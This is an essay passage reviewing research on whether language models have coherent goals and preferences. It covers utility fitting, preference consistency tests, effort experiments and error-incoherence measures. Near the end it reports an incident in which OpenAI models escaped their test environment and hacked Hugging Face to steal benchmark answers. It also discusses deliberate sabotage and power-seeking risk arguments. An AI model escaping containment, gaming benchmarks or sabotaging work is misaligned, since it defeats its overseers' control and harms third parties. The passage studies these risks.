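The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest and were already close to full goal-directedness. More importantly, the tests cover only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may also have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing such an aim consistently and would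 still get a low score.

The more recent *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that an agent moving through a grid coped well when researchers transformed the grid without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. However, cues that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task still affected its behaviour.

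### Whether models have consistent preferences

To find out what models prefer when nobody has given them a goal, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each model, and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers according to

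P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. They also valued gambles at close to the average utility of the possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

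Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent with scale. If they are right, these value systems would be much closer to what the risk argument requires than anything in the games, because the preferences are unintended and cover many subjects.

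Critics replied that many of the answers depended on which option came first. Mazeika and colleagues had asked each question in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. That is a reasonable way to treat indifference, but it doesn't answer the criticism that forced choices show only how a model answers questions. A consistent ranking also needn't reflect an aim. Brown and Young's maze agents had a consistent ranking too, and adding up fixed weights for colours and shapes would explain most of it.

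In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later tested whether the preferences extend beyond the original list. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For 100 of the original outcomes, they wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The table gives the share of comparisons that each of three models passed.

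| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason made every model more coherent, but size did not do so consistently. The middle model beat the largest in both columns.

The test is strict, since a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest score is far above chance. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time also passes, even though its answers don't show any response to the improvements. The results are good evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, and weaker evidence that the models have no stable preferences.

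All these tests use the same kind of question in the same kind of setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which covers how deployment context reshapes models' preferences, describes a study of ChatGPT's preferences among places. In that study, 97% of answers stayed the same when the options were reordered. This consistency doesn't show how a model would act when writing code or running a business.

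### Whether preferences affect what models do

A model that cares about an outcome might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. They first reproduced the earlier result that a utility ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicts its other choices, with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

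They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which were not told what the prompt had promised, judged which piece of work was better. For comparison, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt.

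| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 prompt pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it.

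The rankings may have no influence outside the questionnaire, but there are other possible explanations. People don't always work harder for a cause they prefer, and a model may not believe in the sponsor or may aim for good work whatever the reward. The last row also shows that outcomes can affect the quality of a model's work. Models did worse work when success would have funded harmful outcomes, which developers had probably trained them to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences did predict the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. Their own result therefore shows that a coherent ranking isn't enough to predict that a model will pursue what it ranks highly, but it doesn't show that models' preferences never matter.

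### Systematic and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and looked at how models fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a system that is merely unreliable should fail differently each time. They ran models at least 30 times on the same question and split the error into two parts:

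error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance.

On programming tasks, the researchers counted how many automated tests a model's code passed. Three hypothetical models that each fail a fifth of the tests show how the measure works.

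| Behaviour over many attempts at a task with ten tests | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same eight tests and fails the other two | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in 80% of attempts, at random | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Passes all ten in 80% of attempts, sabotages all ten in the rest | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

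The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did better, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The networks seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

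Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also give a theoretical reason, which is that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave over time amount to optimizing one fixed objective. But counting possible behaviors, like counting possible goals, is a poor guide to what training will produce. They argue more convincingly that small errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and that actions in the world often can't be undone.

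However, the measure doesn't quite capture what they want to know. As the last two rows of the table show, it doesn't distinguish an unreliable model from one that occasionally sabotages its work on purpose, so variance doesn't rule out a goal. A low score is ambiguous too. A model may fail the same test every time because it never learned the necessary fact, so bias need not come from a goal.

The tasks also lack the conditions for goal misgeneralization, because they have clear right answers and nothing in them separates the intended goal from a proxy, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent's failure would probably count mostly as bias, because the agent ran past the moved coin so regularly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They believe the training objectives for their tasks were well specified, and they expect bias to dominate the errors of very capable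 models if the objective is wrong.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Letting models reason for longer overall also made most of them slightly more coherent. An agent that checks its work and retries failed steps might similarly correct many of its errors, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build such agents.

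### Coherence within a task and across situations

Current agents can pursue an assigned objective through a long series of steps. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, several OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark they were taking. Platformer calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

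The models found methods their developers had not intended, so the incident is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems are too incoherent to carry out a harmful plan. But the objective of doing well on the benchmark came from the test, so the attack doesn't show that the models would pursue benchmark answers, or any other particular goal, on an unrelated task.

The usual risk argument depends on a system having an aim that nobody assigned and that persists across situations. Such a system could behave well in most of its tasks and still use opportunities in different tasks to advance that aim. To look for such an aim, researchers could give a model many unrelated tasks, each with a chance to advance the same outcome by doing the task slightly worse. A model with a persistent aim should take these chances regularly, even when the means are new to it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment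 is a step in this direction, but it tested only whether models put more effort into their work.

An assigned task could be dangerous even if the AI system has no persistent aim of its own. If a company tells a system to maximize its profits over ten years, the task covers many situations, and power would be useful throughout. The system would need only the kind of coherence that agents already show, sustained for much longer. Its goal would still be the one it was given, and the danger would come from how it pursued that goal, as it did at Hugging Face.
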